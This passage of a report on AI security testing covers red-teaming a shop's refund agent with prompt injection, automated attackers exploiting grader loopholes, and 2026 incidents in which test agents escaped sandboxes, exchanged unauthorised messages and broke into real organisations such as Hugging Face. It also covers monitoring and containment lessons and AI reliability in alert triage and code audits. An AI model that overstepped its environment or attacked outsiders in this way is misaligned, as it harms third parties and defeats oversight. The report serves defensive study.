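Six thousand attempts are too many to write by hand, so much of the probing has to run automatically. Automation also seems to work better in the Crucible data, which cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles. People solved a puzzle in 69.5% of cases when they used automation and in 47.6% when they worked only by hand. The rate was 76.9% for automation alone and 63.1% for a mixture of automated and manual work.

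The gap of 22 percentage points doesn't measure what automation adds, though, because people chose their own method. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that people have more reason to automate hard puzzles and won't bother to write a program for one they can solve in five minutes. The way they classified sessions causes another problem. They started from rules that labelled any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after three tries counts as a manual failure. Persistence probably explains part of the gap. Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which built Crucible.

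They describe the 5.2% rate of automation as a share of users in one passage and a share of attacks in another. Neither description fits very well. The figure is probably a share of the pairings of a person with a puzzle, since 347 of the roughly 6,600 pairings, or about 5.2%, involved automation.

Nasr and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human testers succeeded in all of them. But the human result combined the attempts of more than 500 competition participants, and only one of them had to succeed for a case to count.

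The balance seems to have shifted towards AI attackers in 2026. Wallace and colleagues had AI models write new attacks against GPT-5.1 in scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human participants when it couldn't try out its attacks, and considerably better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red did best. OpenAI was testing its own system, and Wallace and colleagues note in a footnote that the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it didn't cover. GPT-Red has also had less training in attacks that stretch over several messages, which a dishonest customer of the shop might try.

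People chose the scenario, the place for the attack and the goal before GPT-Red searched for wording that worked. This fits *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which compares instructions for human and AI testers. Human testers can use judgment to turn a description of the situation into a strategy, whereas agents need a detailed specification of the attack method but can work on any interface. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) similarly proposes that a human operator set the direction of a test and an agent run it. It cites a benchmark of 70 challenges, of which the best models solved up to 61%.

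Mistakes in defining success also matter more when attacks are automated. People usually judge the results afterwards, but an automated attacker uses the score to decide what to try next, so it will find any loophole in the scoring. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target model was told to avoid certain symbols. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason, and warn that graders built from AI models can be fooled.

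Training GPT-Red took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent main models, so a shop can't build one. But GPT-5.5 improved a great deal just from access to query its target, and a small team can set that up with a commercial model. The team still needs people to choose the goals and check the payment records.

### Reporting a weakness that has no patch

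The shop's testers find that the refund tool accepts order numbers that belong to other customers, which a programmer can fix in an afternoon. They also find that the agent sometimes follows instructions in a customer's mail, a problem with no known complete fix.

Sinha and colleagues recommend treating an unpatchable weakness as a class, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability within that class. Ordinary security already makes this distinction, with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) listing kinds of mistake and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE) recording individual flaws in particular products. The shop's report would list "the agent follows instructions in customers' mail" as a class that stays open, and record under it the four messages that worked, each with the model version, the number of attempts and what the tester knew beforehand.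 If the report had only the four messages, the shop might block their wording and close the case.

The recommendations then add layers of protection around the model. The refund tool can check that the order belongs to the sender, pay only to the original card, and allow one automatic refund per customer per month. The shop can lower the limit for automatic refunds to €30 and add a filter that looks for injections. Nasr and colleagues got past every filter they tried, but they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Like David C, Dziemian and colleagues want the system's design to restrict the agent. They would also keep untrusted text away from decisions about which actions to run.

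These measures limit the damage even if 1% of the attacker's messages still succeed. Before the test, an attacker who sent 100 messages could expect to make about €200. The lower limit reduces this to €30, and the limit per customer forces the attacker to use a new account with a real order for every refund. A good report gives the manager both the success rate and the amount an attacker gains from each success, and names the person responsible for each layer. Its writer must be able to explain to a manager why the first item on the list will never be marked "fixed".

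The organization may also have to share the report externally. Sinha and colleagues expect flaws that can't be patched to require coordination among more companies and a longer wait before publication. They cite a method for extracting training data as an example. Researchers reported the method to OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

### Testing again

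After the changes, the testers send each of the four successful messages again at least five times, because a message that works half the time will fail all five attempts only about 3% of the time. Messages that had a lower success rate need more attempts.

Then they write new attacks, because the shop may have defended only against the old ones. They also send a few hundred honest complaints, because an agent that refuses every refund would pass the security test. Nasr and colleagues found that filters strict enough to stop subtle injections would also block many harmless messages. Teams under time pressure tend to skip this check, so customers are the first to discover that the agent refuses valid requests.

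The results apply only to the model version that the testers attacked. Providers retire models, as they did with those behind some of the Crucible puzzles during the study. A new model may be much safer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails the company's hardest direct injection test one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier. But if the shop switches to a cheaper model, the new one may be less safe. In the competition, attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 more than twice as often as against the larger Opus 4.5. The shop should therefore repeat the test whenever the model, tools or permissions change.

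### Who should do the testing

The shop could hire an ordinary cyber red team or specialists in attacking AI. Sinha and colleagues call for merging the two approaches, and they support this by comparing 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, and none of the cyber papers did. But none of the AI papers reported agreeing on rules beforehand, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities or exploiting its ordinary software.

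This shows a real division in the literature, though perhaps a smaller one in practice. Companies rarely publish their security tests, and a research paper may leave out contract negotiations because they don't interest readers. The comparison also draws on an earlier review by largely the same researchers. Their point that attackers target the weakest part of a system is more convincing. The vending machine attack supports it, since it combined a persuasive message with a forged sender. The shop's two findings also support it, because a team with only AI skills might have missed the refund tool, and a team with only cybersecurity skills might have moved on after one failed injection.

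According to Sinha and colleagues, opponents of the merger think AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws, and separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) with their own rules. They also fear that cybersecurity's structures would hold back AI red-teaming while the technology is changing quickly.

Much of this disagreement is about who should receive the reports, which is separate from who should attack the system. A shop can use a mixed team and still send its findings to a specialised centre. The case for such a centre is fairly good, because one template worked on nine models in the competition and a report to a single developer would not have reached the others. Majumdar and colleagues describe how a centre could let everyone interested in a particular model subscribe to reports of its flaws.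 An existing cybersecurity centre could offer the same service, however, and neither side presents evidence on which would do it better. Majumdar and colleagues, who want AI red teams to learn from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer to systems whose behaviour is probabilistic.

Their main objection to both kinds of team is that testing a finished model misses the original purpose of red-teaming, which was to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. They want red teams to ask critical questions at seven stages: the first idea, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do.

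The framework has not been tried, so nobody knows how many flaws it would find or what it would cost. It also defines red-teaming so broadly that a shop might struggle to say when its own was complete. A company that rents its model has no influence on the early stages of that model's development, but it does control the early stages of its own agent's development. Someone could have asked at the first planning meeting whether the agent needed to be able to pay out money, before the testers spent weeks measuring how often a stranger could make it do so.

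## Keeping AI tests from harming outside systems

The shop's testers attacked a copy of the agent, so a successful attack harmed nobody. In 2026, several organisations ran tests in which AI agents broke into real companies' systems. These tests measured the agents' own ability to hack. Developers run such tests before release to decide which safeguards a model needs. They switch off the filters that normally block attacks to see what the model could do without them, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone outside it.

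Most of the published detail comes from the organisations that ran the tests. They have admitted a good deal, but they chose what to disclose.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own.

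The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in exploiting software flaws. They ran without direct internet access in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. But they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, and that service had internet access and flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly looking for solutions to their exercises. They also exchanged messages without authorisation, and 93% of the exercises they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

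Staff had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging such messages and saw instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, another alert led responders to evidence that an intruder had administrator rights on the package service. They rebuilt the service, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An alert on 19 July, about activity in OpenAI's own systems, finally led to the discovery.

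The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the activity but chose the wrong response. Because they knew it came from a test, they may have thought it was harmless. The leaders of the July response didn't grasp the significance of the agents' messages, although colleagues had seen some of them in May. OpenAI conceded in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but wrote "could have" in the technical report it released the same day.

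OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the decisions in May and June.

### One contractor and several developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April.

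The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. One fictional company shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

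Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It used an AI agent to search the transcripts, which record what a model did in each run. The search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic (2026) found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

Models from other developers did similar things in Irregular's tests. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI's case at Irregular was separate from the Hugging Face break-in. In May, a Google Gemini model got into three companies' systems after a fictional target turned out to have a real company's name, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped each time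 once it recognised the systems as real.

The contractor Irregular maintains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue. If so, they are evidence of one faulty set-up and shouldn't count as independent failures by four developers. But Irregular traces the issue to a single exercise, while Anthropic says its three July incidents came from three different exercises, so the open connection must have affected more than one. Irregular also didn't say how many incidents there were in total, one of the gaps that security experts criticise in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

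### The test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs (8%), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm. In the most serious case, the human maintainer of an open-source project prevented harm by refusing a malicious change to its code.

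The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed for the test itself. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look unsolvable within the rules, but agents with correct instructions sometimes overstepped too. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it wasn't clear to AISI that models with safety training needed that instruction.

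The 8% rate doesn't carry over to other tests. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, out of 43 AISI runs with that model (21%). The other used GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). The runs weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left online. Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations.

| Operator | Assumed isolation | Actual fault | Time to detection | Notice to those affected |
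|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No direct internet access; packages through an internal service | Unknown flaws in that service; no monitoring of the agents' reasoning | 11 days from renewed internet access to the decisive alert; first signs in late May | Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself; OpenAI told it of the link on 20 July |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | No internet access | Connection left open through a misunderstanding | About three months for the earliest April incident, seven for the January one | 27 July for the first three, though one organisation was still out of reach on 30 July |
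| Google and Meta, with Irregular | Simulated network only | Connection left open by mistake; in Google's case, a fictional company with a real one's name | About two months in Google's case | Google says the three companies know; Irregular says it made sure affected parties heard |
| AISI | Agents sealed off from AISI's own systems, but not from the internet | No limits on outside targets; no live monitoring of the test | About three days | GitHub, the code-sharing platform involved, before publication on 4 August; AISI also contacted others |

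### Skills for running these tests

None of these organisations published a list of the skills their staff had lacked. The five skills below are inferred from their reports: checking isolation, limiting credentials, watching tests live, stopping a test and notifying outsiders. The organisations say they have made or plan to make the changes described alongside these skills.

Before each run, someone has to try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, instead of trusting the design document or the contractor's word. This takes minutes and would probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular. It would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the way out was through a service the agents were allowed to use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) therefore asks outside testers both to verify the configuration and to have the model itself look for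 ways out, under close supervision and without internet access.

The same guidance recommends that testers confirm each exercise has a solution and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. A claim may be false, as Anthropic's was, and the model may then treat real systems as part of the exercise. Irregular wants to recheck fictional company names before every run, because someone may have registered one since the last run.

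Test environments should also contain as few credentials (passwords and access keys) as possible, and each credential should give access to as little as possible. Many workloads at OpenAI shared one credential for the package service, and the company removed it from new workloads in July. Anthropic wants model access keys kept outside the sandbox. These measures limit what an agent can do with the tester's credentials, but not what it can do with passwords that strangers have left exposed online, so the isolation still has to work.

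Monitoring a test as it runs is harder than monitoring an ordinary network. Irregular points out that existing monitoring tools flag most of an agent's legitimate actions in such a test, because its job is to attack. The person or software monitoring the test has to know the scope of each exercise. Checking where the agent connects, as well as how it behaves, helps because a connection to an address outside the exercise is a reason to stop the test, even if the traffic looks ordinary.

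Reviewing a sample of transcripts afterwards, as Anthropic generally did, is a poor substitute for live monitoring. If one run in 10,000 goes wrong, a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 10% chance of including one (1 − 0.9999^1000). Anthropic has since built a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI is also introducing live monitoring.

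OpenAI already had software that monitored models' written reasoning, but didn't use it on these tests. The company now requires it for all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the software would catch the next incident, because staff had improved it using what they learned from this one.

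An alert is useful only if whoever receives it has the authority to stop the test. OpenAI now expects people responding to a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under such a rule, anyone who wanted the run to continue on 27 June would have had to show that the alert was false.

Even this may be too slow. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so an hour could pass before anyone has to pause anything. On 11 July, the agents shared credentials with one another 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds.

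Responders also need to know where the agents are running. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported shutting down everything that used the family of models behind the break-in, but they later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI is now building tools that can halt tests by type of agent or task.

### Telling the people affected

Rules of engagement specify whom testers must inform among the parties that agreed to the test. The companies in these incidents hadn't agreed to any test, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had detected the intrusion. One victim was a security company that the model hadn't been targeting, so the testers had to work out from the records whom to call. A testing team needs someone who can identify victims quickly and tell them which credentials to replace and which systems to inspect.

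People disagree more about whether to inform the public as well. In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, but the developers went public separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Google said it hadn't considered public disclosure warranted because the companies had suffered no harm. Private notice lets a victim repair its systems, and a small company may prefer to avoid the attention.

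The events of July are a good reason to publish anyway. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had made a public announcement two days earlier, and Irregular says it dealt with the fault after working on it with a customer. Without OpenAI's announcement, the connection might have stayed open longer.

A first announcement can also be incomplete. In a follow-up letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether it could confirm that there had been only three incidents (there had been at least four), and which models and period its 141,006 runs covered. The Record lists disclosure standards and legal liability among the questions the incidents left unanswered, so a test team should agree beforehand on who will notify outsiders and how soon.

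### Whether a test needs the live internet

Irregular and AISI both defend allowing internet access in tests because it makes them more realistic. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what they could do with the model. The developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak, which could harm far more people than a badly contained test. Agents may also need to download tools for their task.

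The first objection is that outsiders bear the risk without having agreed to it. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing at all. Since the developers' filters were also off, he was not at all surprised that the agents attacked real targets. AISI itself says that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance.

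Internet access can also make a test less accurate, even though it is meant to improve the measurement. OpenAI's agents went online to find answers, and an agent that finds an answer online hasn't shown that it can do the exercise.

The two sides have moved closer since. AISI is building network controls that allow only some connections, and will require a justification for internet access in each case. Anthropic denies internet access by default, and will consider exceptions for its unreleased models if it and the tester can reliably detect and halt runs that go outside their scope. Few tests may meet that condition soon, because Irregular finds it hard to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Testing against a copy of the websites and tools an exercise needs would be safer, but the copy takes work to build and never includes everything a real attacker could find.

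Most organisations don't face this choice. The shop can learn what it needs from its copy of the agent, which runs with the developer's safeguards on. In OpenAI's follow-up tests, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. But if the shop hires testers who bring their own attack agents, it should ask them who checks the isolation before each run and who can stop the agents overnight.

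## Which security tasks AI does not yet do reliably

AI agents can now complete some security tasks that would take an expert days, but completing a task once does not show that an agent can do it reliably. A success rate that is high enough for an attacker can be far too low for a defender. An attacker can fail twice and still get into a network on the third try, but a security operations center (SOC) that uses an agent to triage alerts needs the right decision on every alert, because staff may never look at a closed alert again.

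### Breaking into simulated networks

AISI measures models' hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to take over. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and results kept improving up to that cap, so some of the seven failed attempts might have succeeded with a higher cap.

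A 30% success rate is already a serious threat because an attacker can keep trying. Five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success.

Mythos Preview failed another range in April, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and AISI cautioned that the failure didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. Plans based on that failure would have been out of date by May, when AISI reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

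AISI also estimates how long a task can be, measured in a human expert's working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) gives AISI's February estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the longest tasks in the set nearly every time, so AISI had little left to measure. An 80% threshold is fairly lenient for a defender, since it allows one task in five to fail.

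The newest results come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. AISI gave it stronger security controls and didn't plant an attack route. To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had spent five months preparing the range, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

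Twelve successes in twelve runs don't rule out occasional failure. A model that failed 22% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row, by the same formula used for attack tests that all fail.

The test conditions also favoured the models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. The machines had automated protection, but no SOC or other defender responded to the attack, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. A router configuration mistake also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Peter Haigh of the NCSC says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security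 team. AISI, however, thinks the models can do more than it observed.

By December 2026, models had completed all three of these ranges, but none of the ranges had tested them against people actively defending against them. Results also depend heavily on the model. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, got about as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was less than seven months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a Claude model about as old as Opus 4.5. Many SOCs would like to run a model on their own servers to keep customers' data private, and they may have to accept a weaker model than the ones reported in the news.

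A model attacking a cyber range can usually tell whether it has succeeded, because it either has the password or doesn't. If one approach fails, it can try another. An agent triaging alerts gets no such feedback, because closing an alert about a real attack looks the same to it as closing a harmless one.

### Why agents close alerts about real attacks

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, the most detailed of these triage tests. It replays four days of recorded computer and network activity through a working SIEM. During those days, an attacker scanned a website for hidden directories and weaknesses, and later tried to gain higher privileges. The benchmark has 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack. The agent gets one alert at a time and chooses its own searches.

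Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising such an agent, using the same alerts, search tools and model (GPT-4.1, from April 2025) for each. The model was 18 months old when the study appeared, so the error rates below are better evidence about agent design than about the best models of late 2026.

| Design | How the agent decides | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches and decides | 40.4% |
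| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews and revises its own decision | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Uses each search result to choose the next search, up to five | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority decision | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes checking questions about its decision, answers them, then revises | 70.2% |

The study gives the rates for Direct-Prompt, Self-Consistency and Chain-of-Verification, and its other counts imply the rates for the remaining two designs. Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best and used the fewest tokens. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens per alert and missed 67 more attack alerts.

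To find out why, Tsegai and colleagues analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations. Searches that returned nothing caused much of the problem. ReAct agents closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of their searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But an empty result does not rule out an attack, because the agent may have looked at the wrong hour or searched for an address that the log stores in a different field.

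Agents keep treating an empty search result as a sign that an alert is harmless because this is usually correct. In investigations that found no records, the agents correctly closed 937 harmless alerts and wrongly closed 211 attack alerts, so about 82% of these closures were correct. In a real SOC, where attacks are far rarer, the share would be even higher. A manager who looked only at the overall share of correct decisions would see very little wrong.

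Some attack alerts are harder because they contain little evidence, but this probably explains only a minority of the misses. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one of the five designs, so there was usually enough evidence to find. Only three attack alerts came from a log entry that was otherwise identical to a harmless one.

Asking an agent to check its own work made its decisions worse. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions during its review, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine's false alarms rose from 8 to 65, while Chain-of-Verification dismissed attacks it had already identified, and the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. In 74 of the 95 cases where Self-Refine changed its decision, it had found no new records since making it.

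The agents also put about as much effort into closing an alert as into escalating one, whereas a careful analyst would search more before closing. Four of the five designs made fewer successful searches for the alerts they closed than for those they escalated.

### A redesigned agent and its limits

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to build another agent, AIDA, which splits the work into four roles:

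1. The Strategist decides what to search for. After at most five searches, it has to commit to a written verdict and cite the evidence for it.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary software without an LLM, runs the searches. It records separately whether a search found something, found nothing or failed to run.
3. The Adversary gets the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
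4. The Judge decides, or orders another round of searches, up to a limit of three rounds. It may close an alert only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the search has been thorough enough.

In one case, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist was 95% confident that this was an attack. The Adversary pointed out that none of the logins had failed, that all came from one internal address, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

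On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, and about 95% of those were related to the attack. An investigation took 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average.

The argument between the roles contributes less than the design suggests. In a smaller test with 300 alerts, the Strategist and the Executor alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system. Adding the Adversary and the Judge cut the false alarms from five to one. The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come mainly from how AIDA investigates alerts, and the drop in false alarms from how it reviews them. AIDA's developers also adjusted its instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which helped it somewhat.

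A bigger problem with the 3.1% is that 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web-server errors, and neither rule produced any of the sample's harmless alerts. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts (2.2%) and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA without any AI. Such a filter would be a nuisance in most real SOCs, because broken links and harmless web crawlers cause the same errors. But its success on this sample means the main test can't distinguish an agent that investigates well from one that simply treats web-server errors as suspicious. The failures of the five standard designs are still informative, because those designs closed dozens of attack alerts that even this crude filter would have caught.

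A second recording from the same collection is a somewhat better test. It includes password cracking and data theft, and AIDA ran on it without further adjustment. AIDA missed 1 of 20 attack alerts and raised false alarms on 2 of the 317 harmless ones. With only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be anywhere from close to zero to about 25%. AIDA missed the one alert because it searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan, so it found the original alert and nothing around it.

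The number of false alarms for each attack-related alert also depends on how rare attacks are. In the main test, 18% of alerts were related to an attack, compared with about 0.01% in the Illinois SOC's data. If AIDA raised false alarms there at the same rate (12 per 1,022 harmless alerts), analysts would receive about 120 harmless alerts for every one related to an attack.

The choice of model also matters, even in a well-designed system. AIDA worked as well with Qwen3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, as with GPT-4.1. With the much larger GPT-OSS 120B it missed 39% of attack alerts, and with Llama 3.1 8B it missed 91%. With Gemma4 31B it missed none, but more than a third of the alerts it escalated were harmless. As with attack tests, a SOC should test again when it changes models, ideally on its own old alerts, including some from real incidents.

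### Trusting a tool that calls code safe

Security teams also use LLMs to look for vulnerabilities in source code. They often give the LLM the output of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser can wrongly warn that a check is missing, or wrongly report that a check is present and an operation is therefore safe.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how LLMs handle errors in an analyser's notes. They used 916 pairs of real C and C++ functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable version and the version in which programmers had fixed it. They gave the LLMs notes from an analyser they had built, and falsified some of them. Some vulnerable functions came with a false note that the missing check was present, and some fixed functions came with a false note that the check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits.

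Accurate notes hardly helped the models, but false assurances made them miss considerably more vulnerable functions. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the vulnerable functions in the comparison with accurate notes and 64% with false assurances. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each lost 19 percentage points. False alarms didn't significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 configurations, and they sometimes helped. When deepseek-chat was given a false note that a check was missing, it tended to look for the check, find it, and correctly judge the function safe.

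The model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Liu and Gao tested whether this was because proving a check is absent is harder than finding one that is present. They asked the same model, in a separate request, to check each claim against the code, and it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the model could mostly have spotted the errors it missed, but it didn't look for them. Difficulty plays some part, because the model still did somewhat worse when a function contained several false assurances and it had to refute them all.

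As with the empty searches in ALERT-BENCH, the agent stops when it finds something that seems to make further work unnecessary. An attacker could exploit this by planting a reassuring comment or log entry, which may attract less scrutiny than a fake alarm.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably solve the problem. Rewording assurances as claims that still needed checking raised detection by 18 percentage points on the functions Liu and Gao used to develop the idea, but by only 7 points on 192 new pairs, a gain that could have been due to chance. Checking each claim in a separate request, and then showing the auditor which claims the code contradicted, worked better. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for Alibaba's qwen-plus was half as large and could also have been due to chance.

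The study also gives some idea of how often an LLM is right when it reports a vulnerability. Without any notes, a DeepSeek model with reasoning switched on found 78% of the vulnerable functions but cleared only 36% of the fixed ones. In a set with equal numbers of both, only about 55% of the functions it flagged would be vulnerable. In ordinary software, where most functions are sound, the share would be much lower. A team can deal with this by asking for a working attack on a test copy of the program, which usually settles whether the flaw is real.

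All the models came from Chinese companies, and most ran with reasoning turned off, so the best American models of 2026 may do better. Each model also received one function at a time, without the surrounding program that an auditor would consult.

### What practitioners report

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, who had come to similar conclusions from their daily work. The practitioners named 15 uses for LLMs and placed each on a grid of usefulness and feasibility. Summarising reports about new threats and writing up incidents ranked high on both. Most practitioners rejected LLMs for the core decisions, such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, or wanted them only as assistants.

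About half of the participants blamed unreliable answers more on missing context than on the models themselves. For example, an LLM that flagged nightly backups had no access to the backup schedule. An engineer who had tried to write detection rules with an LLM found that it mixed up details of different products. A red teamer with an unfamiliar log from a wireless network gave the LLM the device's manual first, and found its explanation very useful. A more capable model would still need access to information such as an organisation's backup schedule. Nearly everyone suggested letting the LLM search the organisation's own records before it answers, but only one participant mentioned using this in practice.

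Some of their judgements may already be outdated. Several considered it impossible for an LLM to unscramble deliberately obscured malicious code. In December 2026, the Astra models drew on cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems to get through Zero Energy. That is a different task, but it makes "impossible" hard to defend. Their main worry, that LLMs would miss attacks, still looks justified. They feared this more than false alarms, and a majority wanted LLMs to err on the side of raising an alert. The standard agents in ALERT-BENCH mostly erred on the side of not raising one.

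The SANS Institute, which sells security training, surveyed a much larger group of 536 practitioners in 2026. According to SANS Institute (2026), 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% the year before. Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, describes the most common complaints as false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident answers that are wrong. The survey also asked how often an AI tool's guidance had led the respondent's team in the wrong direction over the past year:

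| Times misled | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Never | 32% |
| 1 to 5 | 23% |
| 6 to 10 | 20% |
| 11 to 20 | 13% |
| More than 20 | 9% |

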